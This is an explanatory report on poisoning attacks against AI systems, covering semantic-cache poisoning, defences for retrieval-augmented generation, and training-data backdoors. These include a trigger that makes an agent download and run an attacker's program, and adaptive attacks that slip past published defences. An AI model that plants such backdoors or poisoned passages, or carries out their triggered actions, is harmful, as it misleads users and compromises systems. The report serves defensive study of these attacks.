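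GPTCache can't use the same fix, because SHA-256 would give every rewording a different hash. Its developers instead accepted an optional filter in which a language model reviews each match. In tests, the filter reduced the share of questions that received a poisoned answer from 66% to 27%. It delays the start of a reply by 0.2 to 3 seconds.

Wu, Ying and colleagues also found that retrieval can make collisions easier. Some systems add retrieved passages to the question before they search the cache, so different questions with similar passages look more alike. Adding the passages raised average similarity from about 0.77 to 0.83, and an attacker needed a fifth as many planted questions for a comparable success rate.

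### Checking whether the saved answer fits

Wu and colleagues propose checking a saved answer before the cache returns it. A small language model calculates the answer's perplexity, which measures how unlikely the text is as a reply to the new question. If someone asks for the highest mountain in the world and the saved answer describes Mount Fuji, the perplexity is high and the system rejects the match.

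They score the check by its F1, which combines precision P (the share of rejected matches that were poisoned) and recall R (the share of poisoned matches that it rejected):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For a simple form of the attack, the F1 was about 0.87, with a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.84. Three older defences, which inspect only the attacker's question, averaged between 0.37 and 0.53.

The check is weaker for questions of opinion. If a user asks for the best virtual-reality headset, praise for an obscure brand reads as naturally as any other reply. The same is probably true of facts the checking model doesn't know, since "15 May" is as natural a reply to the resident as "15 March".

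In *LaCache*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the check against attacks tuned to read fluently, and 41% to 72% of the false answers still got through. In their own method, a model starts a new answer to the user's question, and the system compares its first 20 tokens with the start of the saved answer. This let through 0% to 14% of the false answers and kept 93% of genuine matches. It added 50 to 109 milliseconds and, by their estimate, preserved 73% to 97% of the computing time that the cache saved. However, their security proof covers only false answers that differ clearly in meaning from the true one, so it may not cover a false answer that changes only a date.

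Zhang, Yao and colleagues look for extra text in the stored question. The attacker's version contains something close to the resident's question plus the part that produced the false answer. Deleting that part should leave a text more similar to her question than the whole was. For a stored question k and a new question q, they calculate

DG = max over s of sim(s, q) − sim(k, q)

where s is any version of k with some words removed and sim is the similarity of the embeddings. For an honest rewording, deletion usually lowers the similarity, so DG is zero or negative. A further test asks whether the deleted words influenced the saved answer, so that a harmless phrase such as "please answer briefly" doesn't trigger a rejection.

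The table gives the share of poisoned entries that each method rejected when it was set to reject about 5% of genuine matches.

| Method | False answer blended into the question | False answer added to the question | Collision with an unrelated question | Added time per match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher similarity threshold | 24% | 37% | 96% | None |
| Secret string before embedding | 38% | 61% | 100% | None |
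| First 20 tokens of a new answer | 39% | 37% | 100% | 109 ms |
| Language model as judge | 72% | 70% | 100% | 4.4 s |
| Deleting parts of the stored question | 82% | 96% | 98% | 0.02 ms |

The last method is fast because the software prepares the shortened versions in advance, which take up 11 to 104 kilobytes of storage per entry. But Zhang, Yao and colleagues built it around a pattern that all three attacks share, and they devised the attack in the first column themselves. They also assume that the model answers the plain question correctly, so the method doesn't help if the false date came from a planted document.

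The method also misses most ordinary mix-ups. The researchers replayed 60,000 search queries with no attacker and a strict threshold of 0.90. Of the resulting matches, 85.8% paired queries that needed different answers, but the method rejected only 3.5% of all matches. A resident asking about this year's grant could still get the answer to a question about last year's.

### Separate caches and exact matching

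If each user has a separate cache, an attacker can poison only their own. This is the most reliable remedy for poisoning by other users, but it gives up most of the savings because one person rarely asks the same thing twice. If 1,000 residents each ask for the deadline once before the saved answer expires, the model may need to run only once with a shared cache, but 1,000 times with separate ones. Zhang, Liu and colleagues also expect slower replies and more storage, although they didn't measure either.

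A cheaper compromise is to give each tenant (customer organisation) its own cache. Employees of one company can then share answers, and outsiders can't add any, though a dishonest colleague or someone with a stolen password still can. This hardly helps a public assistant, because all of the residents belong to the same tenant.

An operator can instead require exact matching for sensitive questions, such as those about deadlines, medicines or payments. The cache then returns an answer only if the hash of the new question equals the hash of the stored one. The attacker's extra text changes the hash, so the resident can't receive that entry. The hash has to cover everything the model read, including earlier messages in the conversation, or the attacker could put the extra text in a part the hash doesn't cover. But a neighbour who words the question differently has to wait for a new answer. The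 software must also identify which questions are sensitive, and it will sometimes get this wrong.

### Linking answers to their sources

A system can store the hash and fetch time of every source with each cached answer. It can then use the fetch times to expire an answer when its oldest source becomes too old, and the hashes to check whether any source has changed.

*Grounded Cache Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shah, 2026) tested a cache with strict rules for reusing answers. For each new question, the system retrieves passages again and reuses a saved answer only if the questions are similar, the old and new passages largely overlap, their versions match, and at least 60% of the answer's main words appear in the new passages. In a test where numbers in the source documents had changed, an ordinary semantic cache gave wrong saved answers to 35% of questions from one dataset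 and 51.5% from another. With the strict rules, these rates fell to 0% and 1.5%.

Most of that improvement came from the system reusing almost no cached answers. On the second dataset, it reused 4 answers for 200 questions, and 3 of the 4 were wrong. Across all the tests, the median response was 4% to 7% slower than with no answer cache, so the operator would have gained little from having one.

These links also protect much less against poisoning than against outdated answers. The attacker's question about the grant retrieves the agency's real page, so the false answer is stored with the correct hash and a recent fetch time. Only the word comparison checks the answer's content, and it can miss a changed date. Shah's program ignores words of fewer than three characters, including "15". In "Claims must reach us by 15 May", all the remaining words except "May" appear on the agency's page, which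 is enough for the answer to pass.

### Deleting answers when a source changes

The links can also run in the other direction, from documents to answers. *FinCacheServe* (Zeng and Jin, 2026) describes a system that keeps an index of the answers that depend on each document. When a document changes or the operator withdraws it, the system can delete those answers at once instead of waiting for them to expire.

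Zeng and Jin tested this with questions about company filings to the US financial regulator. Over 2,230 requests, FinCacheServe avoided 53% of calls to the language model and gave no answers based on outdated filings. In a smaller test of 208 requests, with updates in between, a cache that relied only on a time limit gave 46 outdated answers, while FinCacheServe gave none. The requests repeated the same kinds of question by design, so a service with more varied questions would avoid fewer calls.

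The index needs one entry for every link between a document and an answer, and deletion takes more work when more answers depend on the document. This overhead is modest for a company that manages its own files and knows when they change. A system that reads the open web usually isn't told when a page changes, so it has to revisit pages to find out or rely on an age limit such as the one Mansoor and colleagues calculate.

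A poisoned answer can survive this process because its source may never change. An operator could also record which account's question produced each saved answer. If staff find one false deadline, they can delete everything else that account put in the cache, though an attacker with 27 accounts would slow this down.

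## What can catch false content that passes every integrity check?

A system has to judge the content to catch a wrong date that the agency itself has signed and published. Researchers have tried giving more weight to reliable sources, discarding suspicious passages, answering from each passage separately and counting votes, and removing passages one at a time to see what changes. Xu and colleagues point out that many of these methods look for text that stands out, but attackers now write fluent passages that fit in with the rest of the corpus.

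### Weighing sources by reliability

The simplest method multiplies each passage's similarity to the question by a reliability score for its source. Patil's proposal for government documents also uses this method. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, set the reliability scores by hand: 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for government, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user-written pages and 0.30 for AI-generated text. They describe the scores as assumptions about the health field. The software takes the 15 passages most similar to the question, reranks them and keeps five. The method needs no extra model calls.

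The test used ten questions and 120 health documents, including ten planted documents that made false medical claims. Reranking raised the share of relevant documents in the top five from 48% to 72%, but the number of places filled by planted documents only fell from 16 to 14 out of 50. For two questions, the number of planted documents rose from one to two, apparently because reranking also pushed out genuine documents with low scores.

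This was an easy test because every planted document was accurately labeled, for example as "AI-generated". When the researchers gave planted documents falsely high labels, the method was less effective at suppressing them. The researchers also measured only the search results, so the effect on answers is unknown.

A single trust score for a whole site fails when a trusted site accepts public edits. A government website may carry official guidance and public comments under one address, and a university may host pages by thousands of students. The Dark Sourcery fraudsters put their files on real university and government sites, where a score of 0.90 would have ranked them above legitimate blogs. An operator could score each part of a site separately, giving 0.90 to the agency's text and 0.40 to the comments. The software would then have to record who wrote each passage before splitting the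 page into chunks.

Search rank is another possible source of scores. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses it because search companies have spent over two decades fighting attempts to manipulate their results. For long result lists, the system gives each of 50 passages 90% of the weight of the one above it, draws 20 random samples of two passages, answers from each sample, and then combines the answers. With these weights, the last passage would be in none of the 20 samples for about 98% of questions.

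The tests with GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions fit this calculation. With the defence, one malicious passage in last place left accuracy unchanged at 68.6%, but one in first place lowered it to 60.8%. Without the defence, accuracy fell from 65.4% to 49.4% when the passage was in last place and to 30.2% when it was in first. These passages contained hidden instructions, though Shen and colleagues report similar trends for false statements. Search rank is therefore a useful signal only when good pages compete for the top places, and Germain's article about hot dogs had no competition.

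### Discarding suspicious passages

Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, combine three checks on the 50 passages that the search returns:

- The cluster check computes new embeddings with a different model, sorts the passages into three groups and keeps the largest.
- The wording check compares the question with the first 20 tokens of each passage and discards the passage if they are nearly the same.
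- The knowledge check has a language model answer the question without documents. It then discards passages that strongly contradict this answer, unless they show evidence of a genuine update.

The recommended setting runs the knowledge check only when the other two disagree. The researchers tested it with GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 questions from each of three sets and planted five PoisonedRAG texts per question.

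| Question set | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, TRIS | Accuracy under attack, no defence | Accuracy under attack, TRIS | Accuracy with no attack or defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 67% | 3% | 33% | 74% | 76% |
| HotpotQA | 87% | 14% | 13% | 58% | 74% |
| MS-MARCO | 64% | 4% | 32% | 76% | 82% |

Most of this improvement probably comes from the wording check, which alone lowered attack success on Natural Questions from 67% to 4%. PoisonedRAG's texts begin with the user's question, so they are easy to recognise. When the researchers reworded that opening, the planted texts still reached the top 50 nearly every time, and the wording check caught almost none of them.

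The cluster check is a weak substitute. On the reworded attack, it discarded about 17 of the 50 passages per question. Based on the published averages, these were roughly half of the planted passages and a third of the genuine ones. Attack success fell from 45% to 32%. Running the knowledge check on every passage lowered attack success further, to 15%, and raised accuracy from 43% to 61%, but added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

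The knowledge check can't help with the heating grant, because this year's deadline isn't in any model's training data. In a small test with ten questions about events after the model's training, the check abstained every time and removed nothing. The check also accepts evidence of an update, so a false notice that the deadline has changed might pass. An attacker who rewords the question would then face only the cluster check.

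RAGDefender, described by Kim, Lee and Koo (2025) in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, treats passages that closely resemble each other as suspect, because several texts written to support one false answer tend to look alike. For questions about a single fact, it first estimates how many passages are false and then picks them out.

In an example from slides by Kim and colleagues, a search for the capital of France returns one passage about Paris and three that name Marseille, Strasbourg and Toulouse. The software sorts the four into two groups and finds their most distinctive words, "capital", "France" and "city". Three of the four passages contain more than half of these words. Because this is a majority, the software treats the larger group as suspect and estimates that three passages are false. It then lists the three most similar pairs of passages. These pairs contain only the false passages,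 so it discards them and keeps the one about Paris.

RAGDefender lowered attack success against Google's Gemini from 89% to 2% on the Natural Questions dataset when there were four false passages for every true one. It makes no extra model calls and needs no graphics processor. With no attack, it lowered accuracy by up to 2% and kept 97% of the passages containing the right answer. Its results were less consistent when the system retrieved more than ten passages, and they also varied with the retrieval system. In one called BlendedRAG, it lowered attack success only from 90% to 62%.

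TRIS keeps the largest group of passages, which suits its test, where five of 50 passages were false. RAGDefender discarded the largest group in the French example, where four of five were false. An operator doesn't know in advance whether most of the retrieved passages will be false. If three local newspapers print the agency's deadline in the agency's words, RAGDefender could misclassify them as a coordinated attack.

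### Answering from each passage separately

When a model reads all the passages together, a persuasive falsehood in one can affect how it treats the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, which prevents this by having the model answer from each passage alone and then combining the answers. It was the first defence of this kind with a mathematical guarantee.

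The guarantee is easiest to follow for multiple-choice questions, where each passage's answer counts as one vote. Suppose the system retrieves k passages and an attacker controls at most k′ of them. Among the genuine passages, let v₁ be the number of votes for the leading answer and v₂ the number for the runner-up. If

v₁ − v₂ > k′

then the leading answer wins whatever the attacker writes, because k′ extra votes can't close the gap. This holds even against an attacker who knows the model, the question and every detail of the defence. It fails if the attacker controls more passages than k′, and it protects the leading answer whether or not that answer is true.

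Free-text answers are harder to count, since "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" should count as votes for the same answer. One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and keeps those that appear in enough answers. The model then writes the final answer from these keywords without seeing the passages again.

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG mainly with one false passage out of ten. For 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions, they could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever that passage contained. For questions with short free-text answers, the share was 26% to 38%. These are minimum figures, and the system did better against real attacks, which succeeded at most 15% of the time. With five false passages out of ten, the provable share fell to zero.

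The proof also requires the genuine passages and the correct answer. Researchers have both for a test set, but an operator doesn't for a live query, so they can't use the proof to check whether the system's answer is safe.

The model has to run once per passage, although each prompt is short. In the researchers' timings, answers took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long. Without an attack, accuracy stayed close to an ordinary system's on most short questions but often fell on longer tasks such as writing a biography, where keywords lose too much information.

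Shen and colleagues' method for shorter result lists reduces that loss. The model again answers from each passage separately, and a second, smaller model marks every pair of answers that contradict each other. The system keeps the largest set of passages whose answers don't conflict, preferring higher-ranked passages if there is a tie, and writes the final answer from the full text of that set. With GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, the method's accuracy without an attack was 66.0%, compared with 66.6% for an ordinary system and 60.4% for RobustRAG.

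The proof assumes that at most a fifth of the passages are false and that the second model rarely makes mistakes. With eight genuine passages, the second model has to mark two of them as contradictory less than 6.25% of the time. The model used misclassifies about 9% of ordinary sentence pairs on a standard test. That test differs somewhat from this task, but the proof may well not cover the system as built.

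### A vote on the deadline

Suppose a search for the heating-grant deadline returns ten passages, and the system counts the date in each as one vote. If nine passages give the true date, 15 March, and one gives 15 May, the system selects 15 March.

Suppose an attacker publishes a notice with a false date, copies it to five other sites, and gets all six copies into the results. The other four passages are the agency's page, the regulation that sets the deadline, and two news stories based on the agency's page, so the false date wins the vote six to four.

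The result changes if the system counts independent origins instead of passages. The six false copies share one origin. The agency's page, the two news stories and the regulation have two, because the page and the stories share one.

| What the search returns | How the system counts | 15 March | 15 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine true passages, one false | One vote per passage | 9 | 1 |
| Four true passages, six copies of one falsehood | One vote per passage | 4 | 6 |
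| The same ten passages | One vote per origin | 2 | 1 |

RobustRAG's formula gives the same limit. If every genuine passage states the right date, that date still wins when four of ten passages are false, by six votes to four. A fifth false passage would tie the vote, so the guarantee would no longer hold. In practice, many genuine passages may not mention the date. If only three do, the guarantee covers at most two false passages.

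Counting origins also helps with the clerk's mistake. Suppose the agency's page lists the deadline as 25 March, eight other pages have copied that date, and the regulation sets it at 15 March. The wrong date wins nine to one if the system counts passages, but the two dates tie if it counts origins. The tie doesn't show which date is right, but it gives the operator a reason to call the agency.

### Why independence is hard to establish

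Software usually can't tell where a web page's author got the information. Comparing hashes misses reworded copies, and counting domains is no more reliable, because one person can register many domains or break into other people's. A system that counted domains would have treated Dark Sourcery's posts on different universities' websites as independent confirmation of the same telephone number. Honest sources can also share an origin, as the press accounts of the Minab strike did.

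Grouping passages by similar wording creates the opposite problem. The agency and the regulation might both say "Claims must reach the agency by 15 March", because there are few ways to state a deadline. Software that treats similar sentences as copies could then count the agency and the regulation as one origin, even though they are the two that matter most.

Better clues can show whether two pages share a source. A page may name its source, and two pages with the same unusual mistake probably share one. Publication times, if reliable, can show which page came first. An attacker can imitate or avoid all of these signs, so for important facts the operator is safer choosing independent sources in advance. For the grant, these could be the agency's page and the official text of the regulation.

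### Removing one passage at a time

A false passage can do harm only by changing the answer. *RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026) therefore removes each passage in turn and measures the effect on the answer. One check on saved answers works similarly, by deleting parts of the stored question.

The model first answers from all k passages and then answers k more times, each time with one passage missing. For passage i, let sᵢ be the similarity between the full answer and the answer without that passage. Let ΔHᵢ be the amount by which the model's uncertainty falls when the passage is gone. The suspicion score is

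Aᵢ = (1 − sᵢ) + 0.5 × max(0, ΔHᵢ)

A passage scores highly if removing it changes the answer a lot or makes the model more certain. The system discards the highest-scoring passage and writes the final answer from the others. With five passages, the model runs six times to calculate the scores.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 10.1% of questions when the corpus contained false versions of 10% of its documents. RAGuard also includes a retriever trained to rank false passages lower, which alone reduced attack success to 7.2%. Removing passages reduced it to zero with either retriever. The loss in search quality was small at that level. When 30% of the documents were false, the share of questions with the right document in the top five fell from 31.8% to 27.4%.

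The zero success rate is limited evidence, because the attack was weak to begin with and some conditions had as few as 33 questions open to attack. No successes among 33 questions is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9%. The researchers planted at most one false passage in each set of results, and they haven't yet tested PoisonedRAG's texts.

Several false passages would probably defeat this method. If two of the five say 15 May, removing either one leaves the other, so the answer doesn't change and neither looks suspicious. Kumar and colleagues describe this weakness and suggest removing passages repeatedly, but they have no results for it yet. They also warn that small changes, such as a date that is one year off, may leave the two answers too similar for the score to show a difference.

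The method can also discard the best source. If only the agency's page gives the deadline, removing it changes the answer from "15 March" to "I don't know", so the page gets a high score, just as a forgery would.

### Tracing a false answer after an incident

The same idea works better when somebody already knows an answer was wrong. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes a system that logs each question, the exact text in the prompt and the answer. After a complaint, it hides parts of the prompt text and reruns the model to find which words produced the error.

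In one example, a system gives Sydney as the capital of Australia. One retrieved passage correctly names Canberra, another describes Sydney as the largest city but not the capital, and a third contains the sentence "Australia's capital is Sydney". To trace the error, the software first hides the word "Sydney" in the highest-ranked passage that contains it. If the wrong answer persists, it hides whole passages one by one and finds that the third affects the answer most. It then tests sentences within that passage, and finally shorter pieces, until it finds a short phrase that accounts for the answer.

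A search can stop after one extra model call or take up to three rounds of roughly 30 calls each. That would be too slow to run on every question, but it is reasonable for investigating a complaint.

Cui and Liu tested the method on five attacks, two question sets and six models. They measured how well the characters it marked matched the planted text, using F1, where 1 is a perfect match. The average F1 was 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions, depending on the attack, and 0.69 to 0.96 on MS-MARCO. Existing methods that flag whole passages scored at most 0.34, mainly because they also marked the harmless text around the falsehood. These tests included only answers that matched a planted claim.

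Four small open models repeated a planted answer on 40% to 95% of questions, while GPT-5-mini did so on only 3% to 10%. This suggests that some newer models are harder to mislead, though GPT-5-mini avoided the false answer mostly by declining to answer, which it did 88% to 97% of the time.

Tracing finds the text behind an answer, whether the error in it was planted or accidental, so it should also find an outdated date or a clerical error. Someone still has to decide whether the text is false. Provenance records can then show who wrote it. An operator who hasn't saved the exact prompt, including the retrieved passages, can't reliably reproduce the answer, because the search may return different passages the next day.

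### Attackers who know the defence

As with chunking and reranking, a defence that stops a published attack may fail once the attacker adapts to it. The table shows which of these systems researchers have tested against attackers who adapt.

| System | Attack adapted to the defence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Source-aware reranking | Falsely high source labels | Harder to suppress |
| TRIS | Reworded questions in the planted text | 32% success, or 15% with the knowledge check always on |
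| RAGDefender | Synonyms, rewording and less similar passages | 8% to 15% success |
| RAGDefender | Several different wrong answers | 18% success, compared with 99% without a defence |
| RobustRAG | Any attack within the assumed number of passages | Covered by the proof for some questions |
| RAGuard | Not tested | Unknown |
| Needle-in-RAG | Not tested | Unknown |

Bin Munir and colleagues tested TRIS only against an attacker who knows in general how it works. An attacker who also knows which model computes the new embeddings, or who knows the exact thresholds, might be able to place the false passages in the largest group.

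In Kim and colleagues' tests, the same adapted attacks succeeded against RobustRAG 73% to 80% of the time. Their main comparison used mostly false passages, which violates the assumption behind RobustRAG's guarantee, so the results don't disprove the guarantee. They do show that attacks can often succeed when an operator relies on the guarantee and its assumption turns out to be wrong.

Tests also tend to use attacks that target particular questions. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 31 of the 64 attack papers cover attacks meant to affect a range of future questions or to extract unknown records, but only 2 of the 56 defence papers address such attacks.

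### When the lone source is right

A filter that favors the answer most passages agree on can also reject a correct one. Suppose the agency has just moved its deadline from 31 March to 15 March. Its own page gives the new date, but nine other pages still give the old one. A majority vote among the passages returns 31 March, and the resident files too late. RobustRAG's guarantee makes this worse because it prevents any single passage from changing the majority's answer, including the agency's correction.

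TRIS might discard the correction because it lies outside the largest group. RAGDefender might keep the correction and discard the nine similar pages, but it could equally keep a lone forgery. The accuracy figures for these systems are of little use in judging such cases because they come mostly from benchmark questions on which good sources agree.

Giving the agency more weight helps only if the weight is large enough. If an operator used Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's scores as votes, three user-written pages would have a total of 1.20 votes and outvote one government page with 0.90. For facts that one body decides, it is better to let that body's page determine the answer and use the other passages only to raise an alarm. But a stolen password or a clerk's mistake at the agency would then affect every answer.

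A forgery can match a true correction word for word, so no rule based on the text alone can always tell them apart. As with a hold period, the operator needs outside evidence. Until that evidence arrives, the system can give the resident both dates.

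## How does poisoning retrieved data differ from poisoning training data?

An attacker who wants an assistant to give 15 May as the grant deadline could plant that date in the model's training data instead of in the documents it retrieves. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that make it up, and leaves no separate record of the false date for the operator to find and delete.

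| | Retrieved data | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| When the attack takes effect | Once the system has the false record and someone asks a matching question | After a developer has collected the data and trained and released the model, often months later |
| How much false data it needs | One to five documents per question in most tests | Hundreds to hundreds of thousands of documents, depending on the goal |
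| How long it lasts | Until someone removes the record or better ones outrank it, and saved copies expire | As long as the model stays in use, unless later training weakens the effect |
| How to trace it | Leave out passages one at a time and ask again | Search the training data, or retrain without the suspect part |
| How to undo it | Delete the record and everything made from it | Retrain the model, train it further on corrections, or retire it |

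The US standards agency NIST puts the two attacks in different categories. Its current taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classes poisoned training data for generative AI as a supply-chain attack. It classes tampering with retrieved documents as indirect prompt injection, though that term fits a hidden instruction better than a false date. MeriTalk summarises indirect prompt injection as manipulating the external data sources that influence a model.

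### The 250-document result

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so poisoning them would take far more documents under that assumption. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed.

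The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

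The attack was a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 random tokens. A successfully poisoned model writes gibberish after the trigger and writes normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output and counted an increase above 50 as a success.

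The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave it no visible protection.

Two other backdoors followed the same pattern. One made Pythia, an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, switch from English to German. Its success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, whether they made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. The other, planted during fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples), made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the result.

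### Harder goals need more documents

The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes an AI agent call a software tool without the user's knowledge. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. But no run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the data.

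*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) poses a more serious challenge. Its backdoor is designed to make an agent download and run an attacker's program when a request mentions a file path containing the word "anthropic". The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, then put each through the usual later stages of training with clean data. When 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned, or about 500,000 documents, the largest model produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts. On a single attempt, the rate was 50.9%. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack never worked at any model size.

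Their smaller tests also leave some doubt about whether the number of poisoned documents alone matters. With a string of rare characters as the trigger, 50,000 poisoned documents gave a success rate of 20.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model but 0.8% in the larger one, which had trained on two and a half times as much text. Dilution could explain the difference, but it could also be chance, because each figure comes from one run, and three runs of the middle-sized model with the file-path trigger ranged from 24% to 84%.

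For an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything, the percentage does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much a poisoned share ε of the training text raised a model's perplexity on clean text, compared with a matching clean model:

Δ(ε) = (perplexity of poisoned model / perplexity of clean model) − 1 ≈ C·ε^a

C and a vary with the model's size and how long it has trained. The researchers used larger shares than backdoor studies do, because a few hundred documents would barely affect a model's general quality.

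### A trigger phrase is not a false deadline

Retrieval attacks also depend more on the number of poisoned texts than on their share of the database. PoisonedRAG's five texts per question worked about as well among 21 million passages as among 2.7 million. In the building-regulation tests in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge*, the system cited a single planted passage in all 225 answers under attack.

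The reasons are different, though. A retriever leaves out nearly everything that isn't about the question, so the rest of the corpus can't dilute the false passage. A model trains on the whole corpus, but an invented trigger phrase probably appears nowhere in the clean text, so nothing there contradicts the poisoned documents. A false date for a well-known event has to compete with every mention of the true date. The grant deadline, which appears on only a few pages, might be easier to falsify.

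Experiments suggest that teaching a model a false fact takes more than 250 documents. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a model to accept a false fact typically took 2,000 to 10,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, and more for implausible ones. Shorter texts can work if the test is easier. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on 1,000 statements per country, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". The models then preferred the false capital on 96% to 100% of direct questions.

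That didn't always affect what the models did next. Tian and Rizoiu had each model answer yes-or-no questions about groups of cities, then used a fixed rule to pick the capital from eight cards based on the answers. The rule picked the false capital only 3% to 21% of the time, depending on the model. A planted fact can therefore dominate a model's direct answers but have much less influence on decisions that depend on it.

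### Later training may not remove the effect

Evidence on how long the effect lasts is mixed. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the English-to-German backdoor, but they didn't test whether their backdoors survive the stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Hu and colleagues' backdoor did survive those stages, with a success rate in the largest model of 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last.

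Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found that the effect of poisoning persisted much less. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included short questions and answers favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the largest model's preference for the favoured company rose by 19 percentage points. Fine-tuning on clean conversations reduced that increase to 2.6 points.

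The two studies also disagree about the effect of model size, with larger models keeping less of the brand preference but more of the malicious command. The attacks' different goals may explain this, since ordinary conversations could weaken a mild preference between car makers without affecting a rule about one kind of file path. The studies also used different measures. Graf and colleagues compared the likelihood of two completions, while Hu and colleagues counted a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command.

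Tracing a false answer to its source is much harder when the source is a training document rather than a retrieved passage. To test whether one of five retrieved passages caused a false answer, Kumar and colleagues have the model answer six times. The equivalent test for a training document requires training the model again without it. In Hu and colleagues' study, the first stage of training took four and a half days on 16 high-end chips for a model with only 4 billion parameters.

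An operator can instead search the training data for the false statement, if the developer has kept the data and allows access. But finding the statement doesn't prove that it caused the answer, and the answer may no longer match it closely. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on real Facebook posts from January 2020, which claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's bushfires. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. Of the model's 36 accounts of the fires, 15 included the claim of arson arrests, but only seven of those gave the figure 183, so a search for that number would have missed the other eight.

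Leaving the false statements out of further training may not help. When Tian and Rizoiu continued training their poisoned models on text that didn't mention the affected countries, the number of false capitals rose from 121 to 146 out of 165 answers. Training on the true capitals worked better for direct questions, where the models again preferred the right answer at least 96% of the time. But in the card game, they picked the right capital only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Models that had never learned the false capitals scored 88.4% after the same training.

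Those models were trained on false statements in place of the true ones. On the web, false statements usually appear alongside true ones, and when the researchers trained models on such a mix, accuracy in the game was still 82.7% after correction. The severe result also comes from three runs of one kind of model, so it shows that correcting a fact can leave other damage behind, but not how often this happens.

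### Which defences work for both

Published hashes work for both retrieved data and training data, since Carlini and colleagues proposed them as a remedy for split-view poisoning of training data. Hold periods also work for both, and the delay does much less harm in training than in retrieval. A model is usually months out of date when it is released, so waiting another week for editors to remove false text makes little difference. Graf and colleagues suggest a related check, comparing copies of a page from successive crawls and treating newly added user comments as higher risk.

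Filtering for unusual text helps only partly. Graf and colleagues ran pages with planted comments through the filters behind Dolma 3, a public training dataset. The filters passed only 5.5% of these pages, but they passed a similar share of pages with genuine comments (7.2%), so they were removing poor pages rather than false claims. Having a language model rewrite the text removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims about brands. Hu and colleagues' most effective documents were also the hardest to spot. Documents that stated the malicious rule in ordinary prose succeeded on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 3.2% for imitation chat transcripts.

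False alarms are a bigger problem with training data because there is so much of it. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes a detector that caught 88% of planted passages among those retrieved, with a false-alarm rate of 13%. That rate may be tolerable when checking five passages, but in a training set of 100 million documents, a detector with the same rate would discard about 13 million genuine documents to find a few hundred poisoned ones.

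Voting among separately read passages has a counterpart in training, called deep partition aggregation. The developer uses each document's hash to assign it to one of several parts of the data, trains a separate model on each part, and lets the models vote. One planted document can reach only one model. If an attacker plants m documents, at most m models change their votes, and each change can take a vote from one answer and give it to another. Let V₁ and V₂ be the votes for the leading answer and the runner-up. If

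V₁ − V₂ > 2m

then the leading answer would have won without the planted documents too. Unlike the guarantee for RobustRAG, the operator can check this on a live question by counting the votes, though m is still an assumption. The method is impractical for large language models. A guarantee against 250 documents needs a lead of more than 500 votes, and therefore more than 500 models, each trained on a tiny part of the data.

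Splitting the training data among a few models might still help, though without any guarantee. If a developer split it ten ways, each model would train on about 25 of the 250 poisoned documents, well below the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' tests. But the attacker could plant ten times as many documents, each model would train on only a tenth of the text, and all ten models would have to answer every question.

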